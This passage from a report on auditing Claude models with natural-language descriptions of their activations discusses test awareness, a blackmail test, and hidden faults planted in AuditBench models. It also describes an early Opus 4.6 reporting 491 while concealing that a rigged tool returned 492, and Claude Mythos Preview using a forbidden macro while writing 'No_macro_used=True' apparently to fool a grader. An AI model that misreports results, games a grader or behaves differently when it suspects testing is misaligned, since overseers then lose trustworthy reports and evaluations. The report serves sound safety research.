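- *Tests and real use.* The descriptions referred to a test in 16 percent of cases where the model could have done damage while programming, and on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The figure for real conversations was below 1 percent. On 7 of 16 tests, the rate exceeded 5 percent although the model never mentioned a test in its responses.
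- *Steering.* The steering experiment described earlier, with a vector for being tested, changed the rate in the expected direction on all six tests.
- *Realistic wording.* They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests, turning an exam question about a chemical spectrum into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were too small to be reliable.

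These results make it unlikely that the references to tests are random inventions. But the texts of tests also look different from ordinary conversations. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name, and the NLA may have detected the format of the task whether or not Opus 4.6 used that information. The steering experiment is better evidence because the prompts stayed the same, although the responses did not.

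The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. With 50 descriptions per response, a false reference in one description in a thousand would flag about 5 percent of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

The descriptions can also miss clear cases. In the blackmail test, the model's responses mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't refer to a test. Descriptions that don't mention a test are therefore poor evidence that a model takes a situation to be real.

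### Other cases from before release

The strongest case report is about an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian. The NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the answer, and before the user's only obvious hint, the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would answer in and almost never any other.

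The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the users as non-native speakers of English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is better evidence than another reading of the activations would be, because it doesn't depend on the NLA's accuracy. Searching the training data for answers in a different language from their questions might also have found the fault, but the descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look.

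In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive, because the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where it misreported the tool's result.

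An attribution graph supported part of this account. The model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" from that calculation outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The graph shows where 491 came from, but the conclusion about planning depends on the lack of earlier references to deception. This is weak evidence, because NLA descriptions in the blackmail test missed what the model had openly stated.

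A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview led to a less favourable reading. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, while the model's output mentioned neither. Anyone who read the program could see that the line was false, but the motive that the NLA added is much harder to check.

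### Planted and natural faults

Success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow topic changes a small, easy-to-read part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such trace. Planting a fault with documents also gives the model a written account of its own behaviour, which a tool can then find. The hardest models in AuditBench had learned their faults from conversations and been penalized for confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

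Natural faults can be easier to notice than planted ones. Researchers had trained the models in these games to hide their behaviour, whereas anyone could see that the early version of Opus 4.6 was answering in Russian, and the difficulty was explaining why.

The case reports have a different weakness because Anthropic developed the models and the method, wrote the reports and chose which cases to publish. Anthropic recommends using other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest before trusting it. The reports describe how it did so, but not how many other leads from the descriptions it failed to confirm. If a developer published every lead from an audit and the result of following it up, outsiders could estimate how often the method is right on models without a planted fault.
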